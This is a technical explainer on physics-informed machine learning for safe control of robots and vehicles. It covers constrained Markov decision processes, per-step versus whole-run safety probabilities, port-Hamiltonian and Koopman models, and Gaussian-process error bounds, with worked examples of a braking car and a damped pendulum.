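# Physics-informed machine learning for safe control: what simulation-trained controllers can guarantee

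## What the method is and what "safe with high probability" means

Physics-informed machine learning for safe control is a family of methods for designing controllers for robots, vehicles and industrial plants. These methods combine known physical equations, such as Newton's laws of motion or a heat balance, with neural networks or other components fitted to data. Engineers commonly train the controller in a simulator based on these equations, then run it on the real machine, where it must respect limits on distance, temperature, force or current. Papers in the field often conclude that the controller is "safe with high probability". That phrase has at least four meanings, and a controller can satisfy one while failing another.

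### Policies, simulators and reinforcement learning

A policy, or controller, is a rule that maps sensor measurements to the next control action. The notation here is fairly standard and follows *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026). At time step k, the machine has a state xₖ, which lists quantities such as positions, speeds and temperatures. The policy π gives the action uₖ = π(xₖ). The next state is xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where wₖ stands for disturbances such as gusts and bumps. A safety constraint is an inequality, g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0, that must hold throughout operation. Engineers rarely know f completely, so they use learning to make up for what they don't know.

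Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The algorithm tries actions, records which states follow, receives a numerical reward for progress on the task, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The most widely used variants build no model of the machine. They need very little prior knowledge, but Schoellig and colleagues describe them as needing extremely large amounts of data and offering no safety guarantee. Both are serious drawbacks on hardware, because a machine will crash many times while its policy is still learning to brake.

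The policy is therefore trained in a simulator, a program that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. A simulated crash harms nobody, and the algorithm learns from it. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) says that modern simulators can simulate hours of real-world experience in minutes on a consumer graphics card. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real system does. Training fits the policy to the simulator's errors as well as its correct predictions.

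Some groups train controllers directly on hardware instead of in simulation. Others use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of past operation. This avoids risky experiments, but the trained policy may steer the machine into situations that the record hardly covers.

### A car braking before a wall

A car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a wall. Its state is its speed and its distance from the wall, the action is the brake pressure, and the constraint is that the car must not touch the wall. On level ground, with the tyres at the limit of their grip, friction slows the car at a rate μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v is therefore v²/(2μg), regardless of the car's mass. With μ = 0.8, a reasonable value for dry asphalt, the car needs 6.4 m to stop. On a wet road with μ = 0.5, it needs 10.2 m.

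Suppose the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.8 and the reward favours a quick arrival. Training then pushes the policy to brake late, and it settles on braking 8 m from the wall, which leaves some margin. A million further simulated runs would not produce a crash. On the wet road, however, the car hits the wall at 4.6 m/s, or about 17 km/h, because the simulator used the right equation with the wrong friction value. The policy is safe for any friction coefficient above roughly 0.64, but the training results would not show where that threshold lies.

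Checking the constraint moment by moment is not enough, as the car also shows. At 3 m from the wall and 10 m/s, it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a collision on either road. Schoellig and colleagues therefore define safety through invariant sets, which are sets of states that the system never has to leave once it is inside. For the car, this is the set of states in which the remaining distance is at least v²/(2μg). The boundary of this set also depends on μ, so an error in the friction puts it in the wrong place.

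### Where the physics goes in

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems* (Nghiem, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2023) defines the approach by contrast with purely data-driven, or "black-box", methods, which fit a flexible function to data and assume no prior knowledge of the domain. Traditional "white-box" modelling derives everything from physical principles and takes a lot of expert effort. Physics-informed learning adds known physical laws to a black-box model, in the expectation that the model will then need less data and generalise better.

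The laws can enter at four places, and the braking car has a version of each:

- The structure of the model. The designer fixes the deceleration at μg and leaves the network only μ to estimate, say from camera images of the road. If the design also keeps μ positive, the model cannot predict that braking speeds the car up.
- The training loss, the number that training tries to make small. It becomes a sum of data terms and physics terms, L = Σ ℓ_data + Σ ℓ_physics. A network that predicts the car's speed would pay a penalty whenever the predicted loss of kinetic energy differed from the work done by friction.
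- The simulator. It computes each simulated run from the equations of motion, sometimes with a new random value of μ for every run, a technique called domain randomisation.
- A check at run time. A separate component, called a safety filter, compares the remaining distance with v²/(2μg) and applies the brakes if the policy has left it too late.

These choices differ in when the physics is active. Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, observe that physics in the architecture acts during both training and operation, whereas a physics term in the loss acts only during training and affects operation only through the fitted parameters. They found that 71% of the methods they surveyed build physics into the architecture. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of controllers for heating and ventilation,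 notes that a physics term in the loss therefore gives no hard guarantee about outputs after training, and contrasts it with layers that project every prediction onto the set of states that satisfy the equations.

Even a hard guarantee of that kind covers physical consistency, not safety. A simulated car with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can conserve energy perfectly, but the policy trained on it can still crash on a wet road, where friction is lower. Strong physical assumptions also limit what a model can learn, as Piccinini and colleagues acknowledge, because a model restricted to the assumed law cannot fit behaviour that departs from it. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) notes, however, that conventional, purely data-driven models often lack guarantees of physical consistency, generalisation and safety.

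### The constrained Markov decision process

To train for safety, the designer has to write safety into the learning problem. The usual way is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Its ingredients are a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities p that govern which state follows which, a reward r, a separate cost c that is never negative, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and a distribution ρ of starting states. For a policy π, the expected total reward and the expected total cost are

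J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] and C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

and the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is a budget fixed in advance. For the car, the reward could favour a short trip, and the cost could be 1 at a collision, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. If discounting is negligible, C(π) is then simply the probability of a crash, and d = 0.001 allows one crash in a thousand runs.

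Both expectations depend on p. Training computes them with the simulator's p, but the passengers' safety depends on the real one. For the cost, As and colleagues bound the difference between simulation and reality by a term that grows with the mismatch in dynamics.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count the expected-cost constraint among the most popular of the seven formulations they review. One reason is that the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and then use ordinary reinforcement learning.

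The weakness of a CMDP is that it limits only the expected cost, which can be the same for frequent short violations and rare long ones. Suppose the car must instead stay at least 1 m from the wall, with a cost of 1 for every time step it is closer and a budget of d = 1. One policy brings the car too close for one step in every run. Another keeps it far enough away in 99 runs out of 100 but too close for 100 steps in the remaining run. Without discounting, both policies have an expected cost of 1, so the CMDP accepts both. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism, that a CMDP can tolerate a violation in every run, provided the total stays within budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a safety theorem for this kind of constraint but notes that the theorem does not limit the cost of each individual run.

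A designer who wants a statement about whole runs can impose a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability that a run contains any violation. Optimising under this constraint directly is hard, but a CMDP constraint can enforce it. Every run with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound to define the CMDP's costs. For a run of T + 1 steps and a tolerated risk δ, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe step, and requires the expected total cost to be at most zero. The allowances of δ/(T+1) per step add up to δ over the run, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of any violation. With discounting, the result is off by an amount of order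 δT(1 − γ), which a slightly smaller allowance removes.

The recipe is stricter than it needs to be. A policy that violates the safety constraint in one run in 1,000, for 50 steps each time, has an expected violation count of 0.05. It therefore fails the test for δ = 0.01, although its true risk of 0.001 is ten times lower than δ. This is one reason to work with the probability itself, and *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* derives bounds under which doing so gives a better trade-off between reward and safety.

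### Per step and per run

Many guarantees concern single time steps. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. Hard constraints always hold, probabilistic constraints hold with a stated probability, and soft constraints only discourage violations. The paper writes the probabilistic level as a separate condition for each constraint at each time, which can look much stronger than it is.

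If each step is safe with probability 99.9% and the steps are independent, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A controller that acts 100 times a second takes 1,000 steps in ten seconds. To reach 99% for the whole run, each step would need to be safe with probability 99.999%.

Real steps are seldom independent, so a 99.9% per-step safety rate is compatible with very different shares of safe runs. If one run in 1,000 takes place on ice and fails at every step, while the rest have no failures, 99.9% of runs are safe. The per-step rate is the same if every run has 1,000 steps and fails at exactly one of them, but then no run is safe.

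Boole's inequality bounds the probability of any failure by the sum of the per-step failure probabilities, even if failures at different steps are dependent. A designer who can accept a risk δ over N steps can therefore allow a risk of δ/N at each step. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes this as the historical way of handling "mission-wide" constraints. With a risk of 0.1% per step over 1,000 steps, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

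Many papers still use per-step conditions because they are much easier to compute. Dynamic programming, the standard technique, works backwards through time and needs only the present state to pick the best action. Under a whole-run constraint, the best action also depends on whether the run has already broken the limit, because after the first violation, further ones make no difference to the constraint. Schmid and Fochesato (2023) give another reason in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*. Over an infinite run, the probability of never violating a constraint is zero under mild assumptions about the dynamics, so a whole-run guarantee is meaningful only for a run of stated length.

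### Probability over what?

A probability also needs something that varies. Four things can vary in this field.

| What varies | In the braking example | What "99% safe" then describes |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances within a run | Loose gravel or sensor noise, on one road and from one starting point | Repetitions of that same run |
| The runs themselves | Starting speed and distance, which change from trip to trip | The share of all trips that end without a crash |
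| Unknown physical parameters | Friction, constant during a trip but unknown to the designer | An average over possible roads, weighted by how likely the designer thinks each is |
| The data behind the certificate | Which test runs happened to take place | How often the testing procedure reaches a true conclusion |

The chance of at least one failure depends on the number of runs as well as the failure rate per run. At one crash per 1,000 trips, a fleet that makes 1,000 independent trips has a 63% chance of at least one crash, by the same calculation as for steps.

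Physical parameters are the most misleading of the four. Suppose the road is wet one day in 100, with friction of 0.5, and dry on the others, with friction of 0.8. The policy that brakes at 8 m is then safe on 99% of days but crashes every time on wet ones. The 99% also depends on the assumption that one day in 100 is wet, which would be wrong in a rainier town. Domain randomisation has the same weakness when it constrains only the average cost over simulated roads. The real system has one particular friction, and As and colleagues show that the average can understate the cost there.

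Probability over the data is better called confidence. A policy that crashes in 3% of its runs will still complete 100 test runs without a crash about one time in twenty, so a clean test is evidence about the crash rate but does not determine it. The same distinction applies to theorems about learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* guarantees that expected cost stays within a limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning and of sampling models, so 2δ is not the crash rate.

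A complete claim for the car might therefore be that, with 95% confidence over the test data, at most 1% of 1,000-step trips end in a crash when starting speeds, disturbances and friction follow a stated distribution. Published guarantees often omit one or more of these parts, so the reader has to recover them from the theorem's assumptions.

### Origins

Control engineers dealt with uncertain machines long before they used deep learning. Adaptive control adjusts the controller during operation to suit unknown parameters in equations of known form. Robust control uses one fixed controller that works for every disturbance up to a stated size. Brunke and colleagues explain that adaptive control needs the right form of equation and that robust control applies mostly to linear systems. James Albus used neural networks in robot control as early as 1975. The main control conference, the IEEE Conference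 on Decision and Control, has held invited sessions on learning-based control since 2016. These sessions had included 182 papers by 2025.

Safe reinforcement learning developed separately. Its standard reference on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) is Eitan Altman's 1999 work, and Javier García and Fernando Fernández surveyed the field in 2015. By 2021, according to Brunke and colleagues, the literature had grown from tens of publications to more than a thousand in a few years.

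Researchers have added physics to learned models in several ways. In 2010 Duy Nguyen-Tuong and Jan Peters built a rigid-body model of a robot arm into a statistical model of its dynamics, so the data had to supply only what the equations missed. Physics-informed neural networks, which Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis introduced under that name in 2017, include differential equations in the training loss. They were first used to solve those equations and estimate unknown coefficients in them. In 2019 Michael Lutter and colleagues published deep Lagrangian networks, which build a mechanical system's equations of motion into the network itself. Piccinini and colleagues report that work on such architectures has accelerated since 2020.

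## Building known equations into a learned model

In their tutorial on learned models, controllers and verification, Drgoňa and colleagues distinguish soft constraints, which are physics penalties in the training loss, from hard constraints, which are properties the model satisfies exactly, such as conservation laws. A hard constraint rules out a particular kind of violation whatever weights the network learns, but it does not rule out other kinds.

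A damped pendulum is enough to compare the main constructions. A 1 kg weight hangs from a hinge on a light rod 1 m long, and a motor at the hinge applies a torque u. The state consists of the angle q, measured from the hanging position, and the angular momentum p, which for this mass and length equals the angular velocity. With a dot for the rate of change and b for the friction coefficient of the hinge, the equations of motion are

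q̇ = p and ṗ = −9.81 sin q − bp + u,

and the energy is H = p²/2 + 9.81(1 − cos q).

### A penalty on the equation residual

In its original form, a physics-informed neural network represents the motion itself: its input is a time t and its output is an angle q̂(t). Substituting q̂ into the equations of motion leaves an error, the equation residual,

r(t) = q̂″(t) + b q̂′(t) + 9.81 sin q̂(t) − u(t),

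which is zero for an exact solution. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, write the training loss for such networks as a sum of three terms. For the pendulum, with n measured angles qᵢ and a known starting angle q₀, it is

L = (λ₁/n) Σᵢ (q̂(tᵢ) − qᵢ)² + λ₂ (q̂(0) − q₀)² + (1/m) Σⱼ r(sⱼ)².

The first term compares the network's output with the measurements and the second with the starting condition. The third adds the physics by penalising the residual at times s₁, …, sₘ, which the designer chooses. Computing the residual needs no measurements, so these times can cover parts of the motion that no sensor recorded. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the data and the equation.

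After training, a low loss guarantees a small residual only at the m sampled times. For example, with the motor off, a curve could stay at q = 0 around every sampled time and jump between those times to pass through each measurement. The residual would be zero at the sampled times because a pendulum hanging at rest obeys the equation. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) proves that the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero in this way while the true average error is infinite, and Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, trace well-known training failures to the same cause. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer prove that adding a penalty on large weights, which shrinks slowly as the number of sampled points grows, prevents this overfitting.

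A soft constraint also has an advantage, because the measurements can still pull the curve away from the equation if the designer has put the wrong value of b into the loss. Doumèche and colleagues explicitly allow for incomplete or imperfect physical knowledge.

### Known equations plus a learned correction

A policy in training needs a model that predicts the next state for any action, and a common way to build one is to keep the known terms and let a network supply the rest. Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, call the result a universal differential equation: a differential equation in which a flexible function, such as a neural network, makes up all or part of the right-hand side. If gravity is known and friction is not, the pendulum becomes

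q̇ = p and ṗ = −9.81 sin q + u + N(q, p),

where N is the network.

During training, a numerical solver integrates the equation forward from a measured state. The loss is the distance between the computed trajectory and the recorded one. To reduce it, the training algorithm must compute how the trajectory changes with each weight of N. It can differentiate through every step of the solver or solve a second differential equation, called the adjoint, which keeps the computation manageable when the network has many weights. Some adjoint methods run the equation backwards in time and become unstable on stiff equations, which combine very fast and very slow motion.

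Rackauckas and colleagues demonstrate the idea on a population of predators and prey. They assume that a scientist knows the prey's birth rate and knows that predators die at a constant rate per head, but doesn't know how the two species interact. A network learned the interaction from data, and a search for short formulas that match the network's output then recovered the correct terms. The same search failed on the same data when the known terms were left out. Such a formula is useful in safety work because an engineer can check whether it makes physical sense.

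Nghiem and colleagues describe a related model of coupled oscillators that uses one network for the oscillators and another for their interactions. Because the networks are separate, the model could reproduce the qualitative behaviour of oscillators connected in a pattern that was not in the training data.

The guarantee is narrow and depends on where the network is placed. In the pendulum model, q̇ = p holds exactly because no network appears in that line. The second line has no such guarantee. It always includes gravity, but N can cancel that term or push the pendulum in the direction it is already moving. Drgoňa and colleagues give an example from traffic prediction, in which a network predicts a vehicle's steering and acceleration, and the equations of motion turn these into a path. Every predicted path then respects the vehicle's physical limits, even if it doesn't match what the driver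 intends.

### Port-Hamiltonian networks

Port-Hamiltonian networks constrain the learned terms themselves, through the energy balance. They describe a system by

ẋ = [J(x) − R(x)] ∇H(x) + G(x)u, with output y = G(x)ᵀ∇H(x).

H, the Hamiltonian, is the stored energy, and ∇H lists its slope with respect to each state variable. J describes how energy moves from one form to another, R how friction removes it, and G how the control action enters. For the pendulum, ∇H = (9.81 sin q, p). J has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), R has b in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere, and G is (0, 1). Multiplying these out gives the original equations of motion, and the output y is the angular velocity p.

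Networks can replace any or all of H, J, R and G. The equation keeps its physical meaning only if J is skew-symmetric, meaning Jᵀ = −J, and R is symmetric and positive semi-definite, meaning vᵀRv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The outputs of an ordinary network would satisfy neither condition. Drgoňa and colleagues therefore let the networks produce two unrestricted matrices, S and L, and compute

J = S − Sᵀ and R = LLᵀ.

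Transposing S − Sᵀ reverses its sign for any S. Likewise, vᵀLLᵀv is the squared length of the vector Lᵀv, which cannot be negative for any L. The energy balance then follows in four steps, with v standing for ∇H:

1. By the chain rule, Ḣ = vᵀẋ = vᵀJv − vᵀRv + vᵀGu.
2. The term vᵀJv is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, vᵀJᵀv, which is −vᵀJv. Only zero equals its own negative, so the term vanishes.
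3. The term vᵀRv is at least zero, so friction can only lower the stored energy.
4. The term vᵀGu equals yᵀu, the power supplied through the input. For the pendulum, this is angular velocity times torque.

Hence Ḣ ≤ yᵀu, and over any period the stored energy rises by at most the energy supplied. Control engineers call this property passivity. *Compositional Learning of Dynamical System Models Using Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the inequality holds regardless of the values of the learned energy function. Even an untrained network satisfies it, so satisfying it is not evidence that the model is accurate.

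### How a small error creates energy

Suppose the hinge has b = 0.05 and the motor is off. The real pendulum loses energy at the rate 0.05p², and the energy of small swings halves about every 14 seconds. An unconstrained network that predicts ṗ directly might be off by 0.07p and learn −9.81 sin q + 0.02p. On a 10° swing, this error never exceeds about 2% of the peak acceleration, so it would barely increase a loss based on single-step predictions. But the learned friction term has the wrong sign, so the modelled energy grows at the rate 0.02p² and doubles about every 35 seconds while the swings are small. A policy trained on this model could learn to rely on a source of energy that the real pendulum lacks.

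In a port-Hamiltonian model with the correct Hamiltonian H, the friction coefficient is the square of a weight. If a negative coefficient would fit noisy data best, training can reduce the coefficient only to zero. The resulting model of a frictionless pendulum is still wrong, but its swings do not grow.

Roth, Klein and colleagues (2025) saw the same contrast in *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* when they trained networks on a simulated spinning body slowed by friction. Unconstrained networks predicted that the body's energy would rise at certain points. Port-Hamiltonian networks with an added stability constraint matched the true energy closely, while those without it learned an energy function that deviated from the physical energy of their own predictions. The guarantee covers only the learned energy function H, so if H is wrong, the physical energy of the predicted motion can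 still rise.

Turning a differential equation into a running simulator can also undo the guarantee. The simplest numerical method, explicit Euler, multiplies the current rate of change by the step length and adds the result to the state. With 10-millisecond steps on the exact pendulum equations, it adds energy to small swings at about 10% per second, twice as fast as friction removes it. *Structure- and Stability-Preserving Learning of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nghiem, 2026) instead uses symplectic integrators, which are designed to avoid this steady drift.

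### From passivity to stability

Passivity does not ensure that the modelled pendulum comes to rest in the right place. Drgoňa and colleagues note that ordinary training does not force the learned energy to have its minimum at the true resting point. If the learned energy has no lower limit, the model can also keep losing energy indefinitely. A network with non-negative outputs would set a lower limit, but *Nonlinear port-Hamiltonian system identification from input-state-output data (ISO-pHNN)* (2025) reports not using one because it could destabilise training. The method instead adds a constant to the energy afterwards, which makes the energy positive only within a limited region.

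Roth and colleagues make the learned energy function convex, with its lowest point at a chosen state. They prove that every trajectory then stays bounded when there is no input, and that it converges to the lowest point if dissipation acts in every direction. They tested the method on measurements from a laboratory rig in which a pump feeds two connected tanks. When they extended the test by 400 seconds with the pump off, the structured models correctly predicted that the tanks would drain. Some of the models without the stability constraint predicted oscillating water levels.

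A bowl-shaped energy has only one resting point, but many machines have several. In *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026) allow several dips in the energy but make it rise steeply far from the origin. Around each dip they draw a boundary of constant energy and calculate how strong an input the model can withstand without crossing it. At the boundary, friction must remove energy at least as fast as the input can supply it, so the largest safe input is the minimum, over the boundary, of vᵀRv divided by the size of Gᵀv.

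For the pendulum this ratio is bp²/|p| = b|p|, which shrinks to zero near the turning points of a swing, so the certified torque is zero. This is correct, since even a weak steady torque can carry the pendulum slightly past its previous turning point. In these coordinates, a model could have a positive margin only if R also acted on the angle, but then the angle would no longer change at the rate given by the angular velocity. A learned model can therefore be certified because it includes a kind of friction that the machine lacks.

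Betteti and colleagues also trained a model on half-second flight recordings of a very small drone and used it to predict five seconds of flight. Its predictions stayed inside the certified region, while an unconstrained network's predictions left it after about two seconds. But on a flight pattern absent from training, the unconstrained network was more accurate over the first half second, so keeping predictions bounded does not ensure that they are accurate.

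### Koopman models with limited eigenvalues

Koopman models obtain stability from linear algebra. An encoder network converts a measurement into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. A matrix K advances z by one step, zₖ₊₁ = Kzₖ, and a decoder network converts the result into a predicted measurement. In theory, a nonlinear system becomes exactly linear in suitable coordinates, but it may need infinitely many, so a network can usually find only an approximation. Drgoňa and colleagues train such models with three losses, which measure the prediction error, the departure from linearity in the latent state, and the error from encoding and then decoding a measurement.

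The eigenvalues of K determine its long-run behaviour. A component with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by λ at each step, so if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, the latent state decays to zero. There are several ways to enforce this:

- Drgoňa and colleagues write K = UΣV, where U and V are orthogonal matrices, which preserve length, and Σ is a diagonal matrix whose entries a sigmoid function keeps below a limit. The bound is exact if U and V are exactly orthogonal. If a penalty only encourages orthogonality, the bound can fail. With a limit of 0.99, and with U and V each stretching vectors by up to 1%, K can stretch them by up to 1.0099, which no longer rules out growth.
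- *Learning Stable Koopman Embeddings* (2021) computes K from two unrestricted matrices, L and R, where R has nothing to do with friction. It forms M = LLᵀ + εI, with ε a small positive number and I the identity matrix, splits M into four blocks and sets K = 2(M₁₁ + M₂₂ + R − Rᵀ)⁻¹M₂₁. Every choice of L and R gives a stable matrix. *Learning Stable Koopman Embeddings for Identification and Control* (2024) adds that every stable matrix has such a form, so the construction excludes no stable model.
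- *Operator-Theoretic Joint Estimation of Aging-Aware State of Charge* (2025), which models batteries, moves any eigenvalue that has grown too large back to the limit after each training update.

A stable model can still predict a temporary overshoot. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, so every state eventually decays to zero. But the matrix turns the state (0, 1) into (10, 0.5) in one step. If the first number were degrees above a temperature set point, the model would predict a 10-degree overshoot.

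Control actions weaken the guarantee further. In *Koopman Dreamer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train policies on trajectories generated by a Koopman model. They build K from blocks that rotate pairs of latent numbers and shrink them by a factor ρ, kept between 0.85 and 0.95 in one set of tasks. Actions enter through separate terms, one of which depends on the current state. The limit on ρ applies only to K, and the paper states that it does not prove stability for the full controlled system.

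In Li and colleagues' analysis, the prediction error eₜ at step t satisfies eₜ₊₁ ≤ (ρ + c)eₜ + δ, where c measures how strongly the action term responds to changes in the state and δ is the new error at each step. With ρ = 0.95 and c = 0, the accumulated new errors stay below 20δ. With c = 0.1, ρ + c is 1.05, and the bound on an initial error grows more than elevenfold in 50 steps. Lowering ρ reduces this growth, but it also makes the model lose information about slow trends. The method improved results on most simulated tasks, but they say that using it on physical machines still requires separate safety assurance.

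### From a consistent model to a safe policy

A policy trained on any of these physically consistent models can still break a limit on the real machine. Suppose the pendulum must stay within 30° of its hanging position, which it does as long as its energy is below 1.31 joules. On a port-Hamiltonian model, a policy raises the energy to 1.23 joules, enough for a swing of 29°. If the model overestimates friction losses by 0.1 joules, the same work by the motor raises the real pendulum's energy to 1.33 joules, and it swings past 30° even though both the model and the real pendulum satisfy Ḣ ≤ yᵀu throughout.

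Betteti and colleagues make the same point about their certificates, which apply to the learned model and not automatically to the physical plant. To extend them to the plant, the designer needs validated bounds on outside disturbances and on the mismatch between model and plant, and must subtract the effect of both from the safety margin.

### When the built-in physics is wrong

Hard structure can build in false assumptions that no amount of data can correct. Roth and colleagues note that a network that conserves energy exactly can never model a pendulum coming to rest. Similarly, a Koopman model with constrained eigenvalues would predict that a pendulum balanced upright returns to balance after a nudge. A policy trained on that model could learn to do nothing while the real pendulum falls.

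Nguyen and colleagues tested a false assumption of this kind on a simulated double pendulum. In one run, both links swung over the top and came to rest after a full turn. A model with a convex energy function, which allows only one resting point, wrongly predicted that they would return to their starting angles. The final pose looks the same either way, but the difference in motion would matter for a robot arm with a cable around its joint. The researchers' own model reproduced the full turn because it allowed nine resting points, but a designer using this method must know in advance where the resting points are.

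Friction and contact cause similar problems. A real hinge can stick and hold the pendulum a degree or two off vertical. In the model, friction is proportional to speed and vanishes at rest, so gravity would always start the pendulum moving from there. When a pendulum strikes a stop, its velocity changes almost instantly, which a smooth differential equation cannot reproduce. Betteti and colleagues leave contact to future work, while Nghiem and colleagues cite energy-based networks that other researchers have extended to contacts and collisions.

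A learned correction can account for part of the discrepancy. Adding a network N(q, p) to the equation for ṗ lets the model learn friction that rises steeply at low speed, so that the pendulum creeps instead of sticking. But an unrestricted correction can also add energy, which removes the passivity guarantee. The designer can prevent this by restricting the correction to R, where it can only remove energy. The model then cannot represent an unmodelled energy source, such as a draught or a motor with a constant offset.

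The correction also depends on the data. Recordings of swings up to 20° contain no information about a stop at 40°, and a network trained on them may predict that the pendulum passes through it. Safety depends on how large the remaining error can be in the states that the policy will visit.

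## Bounding the error of the learned correction

A neural network that corrects the known equations does not indicate how large its remaining error may be. The usual tool for bounding that error is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that produces an estimate of the correction and an error band around it.

### Physics as the starting guess

Let z be a state-action pair. The real dynamics are f(z) = h(z) + e(z), where h is the known physics and e is the unknown correction. Subtracting h(z) from the measured next state leaves a noisy measurement of e(z).

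A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The designer specifies it with a kernel k(z, z′), a formula for how strongly the values of e at two inputs vary together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(z, z′) = a² exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²),

where a is the typical size of the correction and ℓ, the length scale, is roughly the distance over which it changes. Given measurements y = (y₁, …, yₙ) with noise of standard deviation s, the estimate m(z) and its standard deviation σ(z) follow from

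m(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y and σ(z)² = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(z).

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, and k(z) contains those between z and each measured input. The estimate m(z) is a weighted sum of the measurements. When z is far from every measured input, k(z) is close to zero, so m(z) is also close to zero and σ(z) is close to its maximum, a. The prediction h + m is therefore close to the physics model h where data are missing, and the error band is wider there.

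Like an unrestricted network, this correction can add energy to the model. Drgoňa and colleagues' tutorial describes how to avoid this in port-Hamiltonian models by placing the Gaussian process on the energy function instead of on the motion. Derivatives of a Gaussian process are also Gaussian processes, so the model can still be fitted to measured rates of change. Every function drawn from the fitted model defines a port-Hamiltonian system, and the spread between draws shows the uncertainty.

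### A band that holds at every state

About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its mean, which makes m(z) ± 2σ(z) a tempting error band. But that figure applies to one input at a time, and only if e really is a random draw from the Gaussian process. A machine has one fixed e, and its controller visits thousands of inputs. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain that safety needs a uniform bound, in which the only randomness comes from the data:

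with probability at least 1 − δ, |e(z) − m(z)| ≤ βσ(z) for every z and after any number of measurements.

For normally distributed noise, a formula that Fiedler and colleagues trace to Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis gives a sufficient value:

β = B + √(2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + K/s²)).

Raising the confidence level widens the bound only slightly, because δ enters through a logarithm. The determinant measures how much information the data carry about e, and its logarithm usually grows slowly. B is an assumed upper limit on the complexity of e, expressed in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, and is not obtained from any measurement.

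The norm is large for functions that are large or change quickly. With a = 1, a correction that changes from +1 to −1 over one length scale has a norm of at least 2.3, and one that makes the same change over a fifth of a length scale has a norm of at least 10. If the norm is at most B, the magnitude of the correction is at most aB.

Some simple functions, such as straight lines under the squared-exponential kernel, have no finite norm, so the theorem would not cover a missing friction term proportional to speed. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, therefore add a linear kernel to the squared-exponential one. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a function can belong to the class for one length scale and not for another, and that designers often fit the length scale to the same data.

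### The braking car with an error band

For the car approaching a wall at 10 m/s, physics with a friction coefficient of 0.8 predicts a deceleration of 7.85 m/s². Suppose the true deceleration differs from this by an unknown amount that is the same at all speeds. The designer chooses a = 1 m/s², B = 3 and δ = 0.05, and each measured deceleration has noise of 1 m/s². After 60 measurements, the estimated correction is −1.0. The formulas reduce to σ = 1/√61 = 0.13 and β = 3 + √(5.99 + ln 61) = 6.2, so the correction is −1.0 ± 0.8.

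The best estimate of the deceleration is 6.85 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 7.3 m. A cautious planner uses the lower end of the band, 6.05 m/s², and allows 8.3 m. The extra metre is the price of not knowing the friction exactly, and it shrinks with more data. If the estimate stays at −1.0, the figures are:

| Measurements | Correction (m/s²) | Deceleration used for planning (m/s²) | Stopping distance allowed (m) |
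|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ± 3.0 | 4.85 | 10.3 |
| 60 | −1.0 ± 0.8 | 6.05 | 8.3 |
| 240 | −1.0 ± 0.4 | 6.44 | 7.8 |
| 960 | −1.0 ± 0.2 | 6.64 | 7.5 |

Quadrupling the number of measurements roughly halves the band. The first row uses only the cap of aB = 3 on the correction, and no data.

That row also shows what the physics contributes. Without it, the unknown function is the whole deceleration, so aB must be at least 6.85. Before the first measurement, the band would then include zero deceleration, and no distance from the wall would be provably safe. The model would also have to learn from data how deceleration rises from zero to almost 7 m/s² as the driver presses the pedal. With the physics, it has to learn only an error of about 1 m/s², so measurements at a few pedal positions may be enough. The physics hardly matters at a position the car has already tried hundreds of times, because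 the measurements determine the deceleration there with or without it.

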